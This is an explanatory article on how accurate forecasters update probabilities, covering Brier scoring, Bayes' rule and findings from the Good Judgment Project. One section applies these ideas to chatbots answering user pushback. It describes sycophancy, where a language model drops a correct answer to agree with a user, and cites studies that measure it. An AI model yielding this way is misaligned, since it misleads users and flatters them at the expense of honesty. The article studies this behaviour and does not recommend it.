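# Incremental Belief Updating: What Accurate Forecasters Do, and Whether AI Should Answer Pushback by Degrees

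## What is a belief update, and how is its accuracy scored?

A belief update is a change in the probability that a person or computer system gives to a claim. Forecasters update when news arrives. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do something similar when a user disputes an answer. Both cases require deciding whether to change the probability and by how much.

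Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 1, 2020, and then reads that a senior general has defected. The story may be false, or true but unimportant. She can keep her forecast at 25%, raise it slightly to 27%, or raise it sharply to 60%. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The chatbot correctly answers 1494, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The chatbot can repeat its answer, apologise and give another year, or keep 1494 while admitting some doubt.

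The Assad question comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to show how updating is measured. An imaginary forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, rises to 45% and finally drops to 9%. Entering the same number again is a confirmation, not an update. Her two updates are therefore 20 and 36 percentage points, and her update magnitude (the average absolute size of her updates) is 28 points. Her update frequency is 3, because the measure counts distinct forecasts on a question, including the first.

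### Scoring a probability

One outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have judged the evidence well. Over many forecasts, though, about 70% of the things to which she gives a 70% chance should happen. This match between stated probabilities and how often events occur is called calibration. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published an early check of calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), comparing 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. Rain became more common as the stated probabilities rose, so the forecasts carried information. But when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

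Calibration alone is a weak test. In a smaller sample of ten forecasts from the same paper, rain fell three times. Someone who said 30% on all ten occasions would have had perfect calibration and no ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier therefore proposed a score that also rewards telling them apart. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Then

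Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. A forecast of 70% scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. In Brier's sample of ten, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, while the real forecasts scored 0.19. The factor of 2 comes from adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no", as Brier did. Many later papers, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), count only one of the two, which halves every score.

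A forecaster's score depends partly on how difficult the questions are. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a person who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.32 despite being perfectly calibrated. The average falls to about 0.13 if both figures are 93%. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, so researchers usually rank forecasters against others who answered the same questions.

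Brier's main worry was gaming. Forecasters had learned to "hedge", issuing whatever forecast would do well under the scoring system in use, whether or not they believed it. His score removes the incentive, and a little algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score she should expect is

2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The first term depends only on her belief. The second is the penalty for reporting anything else, and it is zero only when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.42, a report of 90% has 0.50, and a claim of certainty has 0.60. If Brier had used the plain distance from the outcome, 2 × (1 − f), without squaring it, the honest 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.84 and the false claim of certainty only 0.60, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if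 only a truthful report gives the best expected result. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) consider this property essential to any serious evaluation of forecasts.

The same expression gives the expected penalty for failing to update. If news has moved a forecaster's real belief from 25% to 45% and she leaves her forecast at 25%, she should expect her score to be 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 worse. This is partly why Atanasov and colleagues treat changes in stated forecasts as changes in belief. However, the guarantee applies only to the expected score, and a forecaster who cares only about finishing near the top of a ranking may still do better by gambling on extreme numbers.

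### How far evidence should move a belief

A score grades the forecaster afterwards. It gives her no help in deciding what the general's defection is worth. For that she needs Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds: the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out, is

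new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say a defection of this kind is three times as probable if Assad is about to fall as it is if he will stay. Odds of 1 to 3 become 3 to 3, and the forecaster should go from 25% to 50%. If generals defect just as often under leaders who survive, the ratio is 1 and she should not move.

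The rule can also be used in reverse to work out how strong the evidence behind an update would have to be. The imaginary forecaster's rise from 25% to 45% makes sense if she had seen something about two and a half times as probable if Assad goes as if he stays. Her fall from 45% to 9% would require evidence about eight times as probable if he stays as if he goes.

Percentage points are a poor guide to the strength of evidence, especially near 0% and 100%. The defection that moves one forecaster from 25% to 50% would move another from 90% to 96%. In an example from Arbital's online mathematics guide *Bayes' rule*, the probability of a claim starts at 50%, and five independent pieces of evidence arrive, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67%, then 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The pieces are equally strong, but the first raises the probability by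 17 points and the last by about 3.

Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the distortion. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, so evidence of a given strength moves a forecaster the same distance from any starting point. On this log-odds scale, a move from 50% to 55% is short (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2), while one from 94% to 99% is long (a ratio above 6), although both are five percentage points. Researchers measure update magnitude in percentage points, which can therefore make a large reaction near certainty look small. Certainty is infinitely far along the log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence can change the mind of someone who is literally 100% sure.

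The forecaster still has to estimate the likelihood ratio. Two careful people can read about the same defection and agree on the arithmetic, but disagree about how often generals desert leaders who go on to survive. Much of forecasting skill presumably lies in making that estimate well.

### The IARPA tournament

The best evidence on how people update comes from a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015, five university-led teams competed to predict real events. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page, the competition aimed to make intelligence forecasts far more accurate by finding better ways to draw out and combine many people's judgments. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give "Who will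 be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012?" as a typical question from September 2011. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60%, which Kokotajlo takes to mean a Brier score 60% lower. Much of that margin came from the statistical method for pooling forecasts, so the victory is weak evidence of how a good individual forecaster behaves, and the individual records are more useful.

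The scoring rules gave the volunteers a reason to keep their forecasts current. Atanasov and colleagues explain that a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and that the project scored it each day and averaged the daily scores for each question. A correct revision therefore improved the score more if it was made early. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received a gift certificate for $150 or, in later seasons, $250, regardless of accuracy. A leaderboard showed the fifty most accurate people in each experimental condition.

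At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% of forecasters by Brier score "superforecasters" and invited them to work together in small teams the next season. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas almost all would be expected to lose it if their success had been luck. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. Skill clearly matters a lot. But promotion also brought able teammates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. For that reason, Atanasov and colleagues, who found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, include superforecasters in their main analysis only for the seasons before their promotion.

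### When the new information is an objection

The chatbot with the treaty question has received pushback, which is a user's objection to a model's answer. The test messages in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) range from a plain "I don't think that's correct", through versions that name another answer, to versions that add a justification or cite a journal article. A bare objection, such as "are you sure?", is one that contains no new evidence or argument. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the usual benchmarks each use only one form of pushback. Two benchmarks can therefore give different results for the same model simply because they use different forms.

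A model is sycophantic when it moves toward a user's view by more than the evidence warrants, so a changed answer is not sycophantic in itself. *Don't Blame The Preferences* sorts changes by their result, calling a change from a correct answer to a wrong one "regressive" sycophancy and a change from a wrong answer to a correct one "progressive" sycophancy. These changes are easy to count, but the counts don't show whether the evidence justified them. A model that gives up a wrong answer merely because the user sounded annoyed has reasoned badly, even if its new answer is correct. It may have reasoned quite well if it gave up a correct answer because the user supplied a convincing but invented citation. A challenge can also prompt a model to find its own mistake, and in *Room to Reconsider* (2026) this self-correction had a larger effect than sycophancy once the models had space to reason.

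To judge whether a model moved too far, a researcher needs a standard for how far it should have moved. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule. Its experiments treat the user's stated belief as evidence and compare the model's revised probability with the one the rule gives. They also attribute the same belief to a third party to measure, in log-odds, how much further the model moves because the belief is the user's own. The standard is harder to apply in ordinary conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that usually nobody knows how confident the model was to begin with or how informative the user is.

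The Brier score also works for a model that states a probability, as long as the true answer is known. A model that gives the correct answer, 1494, a probability of 90% scores 0.02. If the user's remark lowers that probability to 60%, the score worsens to 0.32, and if the model gives in and lowers it to 10%, the score is 1.62.

Findings about forecasters carry over less easily to chatbots. A report from Syria does not depend on what the forecaster predicted, whereas a user objects because of what the model said, and may want a particular answer. The volunteers in the main analysis by Atanasov and colleagues worked alone and could not see each other's forecasts, so they were not responding to anyone who had disputed their numbers. Applying their habits to chatbots therefore requires an argument that what works for responding to news also works for responding to disagreement.

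When a user objects, a model that follows a hold-or-yield rule either keeps its answer unchanged or replaces it with the user's. A model that uses graded updating changes its confidence in proportion to the evidence in the objection, and changes its answer only if another one has become more probable. It can keep saying 1494 and still report that it is less sure than before.

"Graded" here means proportionate to the evidence, so a graded update can be large. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a museum opens on Mondays. If the user types "are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, the question carries no information and the model should stay at 90%. If the user is slightly more likely to ask when an answer is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against the answer, the model's confidence should fall to 88%. If the user pastes in the museum's current notice saying that it closes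 on Mondays, and such a notice is a hundred times as probable if the answer is wrong, the model should fall to about 8% and change its answer at once. Falling only to 85% after seeing that notice would be a serious underreaction.

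## How often and how far do accurate forecasters revise?

In the IARPA tournament, the most accurate volunteers tended to revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, with revisions averaging about 20 percentage points.

Researchers first noticed that accurate forecasters revise often. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events during two years of the tournament. According to Kokotajlo's summary, people who made more forecasts on the same question were more accurate, as were people who deliberated longer. Kokotajlo ranks the number of forecasts per question second among the factors associated with success, after past performance. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) mainly tested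 a short training course, but Atanasov and colleagues credit them with finding the same link between frequent updating and accuracy.

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. The book says that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicted who became a superforecaster roughly three times as powerfully as intelligence did (passage reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*). Perpetual beta combines a habit with an attitude, so it is hard to know how much the updating contributed. The book also gave examples of accurate forecasters revising in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues were the first to test whether the size of the steps predicted accuracy across a large group.

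Some laboratory research suggests that people usually revise their beliefs too little, in which case larger revisions should be a sign of skill. Other research suggests that people overreact to vivid or recent news, which would favor smaller revisions.

### Separating the habits from the scores

The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and updated on at least ten questions. Together they forecast on 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. The average forecaster attempted 113 questions and updated on only 43 of them, so most of her first forecasts never changed.

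For each person, Atanasov and colleagues calculated update frequency, update magnitude and the share of forecasts that were confirmations (one in four for the imaginary forecaster on the Assad question). They averaged the size of a person's revisions within each question and then across questions, so a question with ten revisions counted the same as a question with one.

Comparing these habits with scores on the same questions would have been misleading. Suppose a government that looked secure falls overnight. Everyone who expected it to survive gets a bad score and also makes a large revision, so large revisions and bad scores will appear together even if all the forecasters are equally skilled. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus, has this problem. It found that the crowd did worse on questions where its forecast moved more.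 One reader wondered whether this meant that updating made predictions worse. Another suggested that the early forecasts on those questions were just far from the later ones. The analysis counted only movement in the second half of the time each question was open, which may reduce the problem but can't remove it.

Atanasov and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly dividing each forecaster's questions into two halves. They measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this for 50 divisions, which gave 100 sets of results, and reported the set closest to the middle. They also scored each forecaster relative to everyone else who had answered the same question, because the volunteers chose their own questions.

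Forecasters' updating habits were very stable. The correlation between a person's results on one half of the questions and on the other was 0.98 for update frequency, 0.83 for the share of confirmations, and 0.79 for update magnitude, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. A manager could therefore learn how a new analyst updates well before enough questions had resolved to show how accurate she was.

### What the habits predicted

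All three habits predicted accuracy on the other half of the questions. Each coefficient below is the change in a forecaster's standardised Brier score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the habit, holding training and the other two habits constant. A negative coefficient means better accuracy. The last two columns give the results as ordinary Brier scores for an untrained forecaster, who would score 0.36 with average levels of all three habits.

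| Habit | Coefficient | Score if one standard deviation below average | Score if one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | −0.079 | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts per question) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts per question) |
| Update magnitude | 0.098 | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
| Share of confirmations | 0.028 | 0.35 (1% of forecasts) | 0.37 (37% of forecasts) |

These are moderate differences. On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a 56% probability scores 0.39, and giving it 59% scores 0.33. The three habits and training together accounted for 28% of the variation in accuracy between people.

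The researchers also had test results for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness for 382 of the forecasters. When they added these to the analysis, magnitude was still the strongest predictor. Frequency and fluid intelligence (skill at reasoning through unfamiliar problems) had coefficients of nearly equal size, 0.060 and 0.064. Tetlock and Gardner, by contrast, reported that perpetual beta was three times as strong a predictor as intelligence, but they were predicting who would reach the top 2% and used a broader measure.

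A track record was much more informative than any updating habit. When Atanasov and colleagues added each person's accuracy on the first half of the questions to their model, it had a coefficient of 0.173, while the coefficients for update frequency and magnitude shrank to −0.037 and 0.024. The text of their article mistakenly prints the magnitude coefficient with a minus sign, but it is positive in their table and in 97 of the 100 sets of results. Updating habits are therefore most useful for judging people who don't yet have a track record.

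To show how frequency and magnitude combine, the researchers divided the forecasters at the median of each, 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 percentage points. They then broke each group's Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.583 for every group. It is the score a forecaster would get by using each outcome's overall frequency as its probability. Calibration error is the penalty for probabilities that don't match how often events happen, and discrimination is the reward for giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

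| Size and frequency of updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The gap between the best group and the worst is 0.140, which on a yes-or-no question is equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 62% instead of 54%. Better calibration accounts for only 0.021 of that gap, and the other 0.119 comes from discrimination. The people who made small, frequent updates therefore did better mostly because they were better at telling which events would happen, and they could not have gained that advantage just by giving more cautious percentages.

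The two habits also seem worth more together than apart. Forecasters who only took small steps did better than the worst group by 0.038, those who only updated often did better by 0.058, and those who did both did better by more than the sum of these two figures. Some of this extra advantage may come from the crude division at the median. People who updated often also tended to take smaller steps, so the members of the best group may have been further from the median on both measures.

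### Good beginnings and good endings

The frequency and magnitude of updates are less closely related than the phrase "small, frequent updates" implies. Their correlation was −0.26, so each explains less than 8% of the variation in the other. They also predict accuracy at different times.

Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate from the start. Those whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller made first forecasts that were 0.12 better on the standardised scale, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 better. How often forecasters updated had no relation to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but those who updated one standard deviation more often made last forecasts that were 0.18 better. When the researchers divided each question's life into thirds, they found that the advantage of small steps had disappeared by the final third, while the advantage of frequent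 updating had roughly tripled since the first.

Forecasters who start closer to the right answer have less far to move, which explains much of the link between small steps and good first forecasts. For example, if two forecasters start at 10% and 60% and each make a single revision to 0% for an event that doesn't happen, their update magnitudes are 10 and 60 points. Atanasov and colleagues describe the link in terms of self-knowledge, saying that people whose first forecasts were good seem to have known that they needed only small corrections.

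The result for last forecasts also needs some care, because prediction gets easier as a question nears its end. A frequent updater's last forecast is likely to come later than that of someone who gave up after a month, and that alone would make it more accurate. But when the researchers compared individual forecasts, adjusting for when people made them and how many they had made before, frequent updaters still had an advantage of about 0.08 on the standardised scale, so late timing cannot be the whole explanation.

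Forecasters who updated often tended to differ from those who updated in small steps. Frequent updaters logged in more, attempted more questions and clicked on more of the tournament website's news links. They knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, but they did not have higher fluid intelligence. Those who updated in small steps had higher fluid intelligence, as measured by pattern puzzles, reasoning problems and numerical questions, but were no more knowledgeable or open-minded than others. They also logged in less often and clicked on no more news.

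In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updaters to the hare. The comparison is helpful, but the differences in temperament are modest. Test scores, training and the other updating habit together explained only about 15% of the variation in update size and 17% in update frequency. The news-reading data cover two of the four seasons and exclude anything people read elsewhere.

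### Why re-entering the same forecast is a bad sign

Volunteers who confirmed their forecasts more often did not make smaller changes when they revised. The correlation was 0.02, so whether to revise and how far to revise seem to have been separate decisions. A cautious statistical model, by contrast, would make small changes and often make none. We therefore can't assume that frequent confirmation is a good sign just because small changes are.

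The evidence against confirming is much weaker than the evidence for small steps. Taken alone, a person's share of confirmations had almost no relation to her accuracy on other questions (a correlation of 0.04). Confirming was linked to lower accuracy only when the researchers compared people who updated about equally often, and the link became too small to detect when they also accounted for intelligence. The simple correlation hid this link because people who often returned to a question made more confirmations but also more updates, which went with higher accuracy. Atanasov's statement in Scientific American that people with a strong tendency to confirm were generally inaccurate is therefore too strong.

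Still, confirming an earlier forecast might be a mistake, because most questions in the tournament asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and on such questions time passing without the event is evidence against it. Say a forecaster gives Assad a 25% chance of losing power within nine months and thinks every month equally risky. If half the time passes and he is still in power, the chance that he falls in the remaining half is 1 − √0.75, or about 13%. After two-thirds of the time, it is 9%. Re-entering 25% at the halfway point because nothing has happened would worsen her expected Brier score by 0.03. A forecaster who accounts for the time left will instead lower her estimate in a series of small steps.

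Rounding may partly explain why forecasters confirm an old figure and then change it by a large amount. After zero, the most common sizes of revision were 10 points and 5 points. A forecaster who uses only multiples of 5 can't record a fall from 25% to 22%, so she may confirm 25% until she sees reason for a larger change. But if rounding were the main explanation, forecasters who confirmed often would also make larger revisions, and they did not.

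Pride could also keep people from revising. Tetlock and Gardner describe Jean-Pierre Beugoms, a superforecaster and West Point graduate who prided himself on changing his opinions faster than his teammates. Military questions were an exception, because he felt he ought to be good at them. He said he might spend a few days in denial after realising he was wrong. In the tournament data, people with lower fluid intelligence confirmed their existing forecasts more often, which suggests that some confirmations came from failing to see what had changed. We can't tell from the data how many came from reluctance to admit it.

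### Does the pattern hold on every kind of question?

Deadlines also matter for the main finding. On 73% of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues classified, timing was relevant and the status quo survived, so a forecaster who steadily lowered her probability would usually have done well. The coefficient for magnitude was 0.087 on these questions but only 0.028 on the rest, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The coefficient for frequency differed less, at −0.053 and −0.045 respectively.

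Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the smaller set of questions, so the weak result may just reflect a lack of data. But it does undercut the article's statements that magnitude was significantly related to accuracy in every check and that the results would hold if more questions had ended in change. The second statement seems reasonable for the frequency of updates, but it remains uncertain whether small steps are a mark of skill when the world changes abruptly, and not just when it mostly stays the same.

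Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not apply to sport, where one event can transform a match, or to drug trials, where the data arrive in a few very informative batches. They also cite an apparently contrary result from supply-chain planning, where Fildes and colleagues found in 2009 that experts who made small adjustments to a statistical forecast made it worse, while those who made large adjustments improved it. To explain the difference, Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people are better at knowing how far to trust their own past estimates than a model's, and that some professionals tinker with forecasts to look attentive. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has support from the tournament data, in which everyone revised their own numbers.

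### Superforecasters and the 3.5% figure

Atanasov and colleagues analysed 175 superforecasters separately, using the forecasts they made after their promotion. The superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their revisions averaged 11 points instead of 20. These differences can't be attributed to talent alone, because every superforecaster had received training and worked in a team of 12 to 15 people.

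Among the superforecasters, those who took smaller steps were more accurate, and the coefficient (0.100) was almost the same as for ordinary volunteers. The coefficients for frequency and confirmations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. One reason is the smaller sample, and another may be diminishing returns, since the coefficient for frequency was also about a third smaller than for ordinary volunteers. A forecaster who makes a second forecast probably catches something important they would otherwise have missed, but a sixth forecast may not help in the same way.

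Popular accounts often give a much smaller average change for superforecasters, 3.5%. The closest match is in *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. It compares 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open, a public website, on 108 questions that appeared on both platforms over six years. The superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and moved by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while the public users made 2.8 forecasts and moved by 5.9 points.

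Part of the difference between 3.6 and 11 points probably comes from the setting. Karvetski's questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, about twice as long as those in the tournament, and the superforecasters revised twice as often. If people cover a similar distance in more steps, each step will be shorter. But more frequent revision can't explain why the public users' average step was 5.9 points, compared with 20 for the tournament's ordinary volunteers. The public users made only slightly more forecasts per question, so Karvetski was very likely measuring something different.

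The white paper doesn't set out the calculation, but the method of averaging could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose one forecaster makes a single update of 20 points and another makes ten updates of 2 points each. Averaging each forecaster's updates first and then averaging the two results, as Atanasov and colleagues do, gives 11 points. Averaging all eleven updates together gives 3.6 points, because ten of them come from the forecaster who makes small changes. Counting confirmations as changes of zero would also lower the average, as would averaging over every possible answer to a question. If a question has five answers and a forecaster shifts 10 points from one to another, the average change per answer is 4 points.

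The 3.5% figure is therefore a poor target for anyone trying to forecast better, since it depends heavily on who is counting and how. Karvetski's comparison gives the original finding some support because it shows a similar ratio on a different platform. Superforecasters' steps were 55% as large as those of ordinary volunteers in the tournament, and 61% as large as those of public users in Karvetski's data. The superforecasters were also more accurate than the public users when members of both groups forecast the same question on the same day, with an average Brier score of 0.166 compared with 0.259. But the company had an interest in showing that its forecasters were good, and it compared people chosen for their accuracy with anyone who had signed up to a website. The comparison also doesn't test whether small steps distinguish better from worse forecasters within either group.

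## Do small steps make forecasters accurate?

Small steps alone probably don make forecasters accurate. The tournament's most accurate volunteers took small steps, but the best explanation is that they started near the right answer and had steadier judgment, so they had less to correct. If that is right, an inaccurate forecaster who only made her revisions smaller would gain nothing and might do worse.

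The Good Judgment Project never randomly assigned people to update in small or large steps, so the evidence on cause and effect is indirect. The first piece of evidence is a mathematical result about how much a rational person's forecasts should move.

### How much should a rational forecast move?

A rational forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If she is at 25% today but expects to be at 35% on average tomorrow, she already has reason to think 25% is too low and should move to 35% now. She may still be able to guess the direction of her next update, but if a move in one direction is more likely, the less likely move in the other direction must be larger to balance it.

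Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this property to work out how far forecasts should move in total. They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Let p be the current forecast and p′ the next one. Because the average of p′ is p, the expected movement in one step is

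average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p²

The two right-hand sides are identical. On average, then, a rational forecaster moves exactly as much as she reduces her uncertainty. This is true of every step, so it is also true of all the steps added together. Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, and therefore

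expected total movement = p(1 − p)

where p is now the first forecast and the total includes the final jump to 0% or 100%.

In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, so her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and her movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.1875, which matches the expected movement.

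The imaginary forecaster on the Assad question also started at 25%, then went to 45% and 9%. Assad was still president at the deadline, so her last move was to 0%. Her total movement was 0.2² + 0.36² + 0.09² = 0.178, slightly less than the 0.1875 expected of a rational person, even though her forecasts look erratic.

However, the benchmark is useful mainly for averages over many questions, because a single question can't show much. If Assad had fallen while she was at 9%, her total would have been 0.998. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, which would take more than ten swings of 50 points each. They also show that too little movement on one question can't prove a forecaster irrational, because some rational forecasters will usually see nothing worth reacting to.

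It also shows that Bayes' rule doesn't require small steps. A forecaster who starts at 30% has an expected total of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each step of 5 percentage points uses up 0.0025 of this, so she would take about 84 steps on average. Each step of 20 points uses up 0.04, so she would take about five. Either pattern can be rational, depending on whether the news arrives in many small pieces or a few large ones.

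Small steps must be frequent to achieve much. If the forecaster at 30% makes only two 5-point updates before the outcome is announced, almost all her movement will come in the final jump to 0% or 100%. She could be entirely rational and still have learned very little about the event before it was settled.

### Did the volunteers move too much?

Atanasov and colleagues subtracted the benchmark from each forecaster's actual movement and called the result excess volatility. It should average zero for a group of rational forecasters. Forecasters whose steps were smaller than the median had an average excess of 0.006, barely distinguishable from zero, while those with larger steps averaged 0.074. For someone starting at 30%, these figures would mean about 3% and 35% more movement than the benchmark. How often people updated mattered less. Frequent updaters had an average excess of 0.024, and infrequent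 ones 0.044.

Augenblick and Rabin ran their own test on data from the same tournament, covering 3,408 forecasters and 291 events between 2011 and 2014. Forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64% of forecasters showed this excess movement. The tendency persisted in individuals, with a correlation of 0.71 between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year among people who made more forecasts than average.

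The comparison between the two groups is partly circular, because people chosen for making large changes will tend to have a large sum of squared changes, so it doesn't by itself show that they were overreacting to the news.

A poor first forecast can also produce excess volatility without any overreaction. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to events that happen 30% of the time, and doesn't update until the outcome is known, her average movement is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, far above the benchmark of 0.09. In the tournament, people who took large steps also tended to make worse first forecasts, so some of their excess volatility probably came from those forecasts.

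### What if everyone had taken larger or smaller steps?

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether different step sizes would have made people more accurate. They recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or up to 30% larger, leaving the first forecast unchanged and capping results at 0% and 100%. The forecasts on the Assad question become 25%, 51% and 4% with updates 30% larger, and 25%, 39% and 14% with updates 30% smaller. The researchers then scored the last forecast on each question.

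Shrinking forecasters' updates made their scores up to 4% worse, which is evidence against the idea that small steps cause accuracy. Enlarging updates by 20% to 30% improved scores by 0.3% on average, and even the forecasters who already took small steps would have gained 0.7% from larger ones. With larger updates, 65% of people would have scored better, and 25% would have scored better with smaller ones. The other 10% would not have gained from any of the changes tested.

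All these effects are small compared with the differences between people. Small-step forecasters' last forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the 0.29 of large-step forecasters, although the article puts the gap at 30%. An employer would therefore gain much more by hiring people who naturally take small steps than by getting existing staff to take smaller or larger ones.

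Atanasov and colleagues conclude from the simulation that forecasters reacted slightly too little to new information. This seems to contradict the finding that they moved too much, but the two tests measure different things. The simulation multiplies all of a person's updates by the same factor, so her movements up and down cancel out. Unless a forecast hits 0% or 100%, the simulated last forecast is simply

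first forecast + factor × (last forecast − first forecast)

The simulation tests only whether people's final forecasts were far enough from their first ones, while the volatility measure also counts every change in between.

For example, suppose a forecaster goes from 40% to 65%, 30%, 55% and finally 20% on an event that doesn't happen. Her total movement, including the last drop to zero, is 0.41, well above the benchmark of 0.24. Yet making every update 30% larger would take her last forecast from 20% to 14% and improve its score from 0.08 to 0.04. So she moved too much overall, but her last forecast was still too high. Larger updates would also have made her intermediate forecasts swing more, but the simulation didn't score those.

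Several kinds of error could produce this combination. One is base-rate neglect, which here means giving too little weight to what one already believed. Augenblick and Rabin show that, over a long series of signals, someone who does this will change her beliefs more than a rational person but end up less certain, because she keeps underweighting earlier evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, which could have the same effect.

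Missing information is harder to detect. A forecaster who never sees an important report can still pass the volatility test, because her forecasts match those of a rational person with fewer sources. Passing therefore shows only that small-step forecasters moved their forecasts by roughly the right amount for the evidence they used, not that they used all the available evidence.

### What the training experiment can prove

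At the start of each season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned about half the new participants to roughly an hour of training on finding base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining conflicting sources, and updating on new information. The training improved accuracy by about 8% to 10%. It did not advise people to take small steps, but trained forecasters' updates were 12% smaller on average. They also updated 15% more often, although that difference could have been due to chance.

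Atanasov and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of training's effect on accuracy came through smaller updates. Training reduced update magnitude by 0.22 standard deviations. Among people with the same training status, those whose update magnitude was one standard deviation lower had standardised Brier scores that were 0.13 better. Multiplying these figures gives 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect of 0.098, though the plausible range is wide, from 9% to 55%. The same calculation for update frequency gives 17%, with a range that includes zero.

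From this, the article concludes that training made people take smaller steps, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment supports only the first half of that claim. The researchers randomly assigned training but not step size, so the experiment can show how training affected step size and accuracy, but not how step size affected accuracy. That part of the calculation still relies on the correlation between taking small steps and forecasting well.

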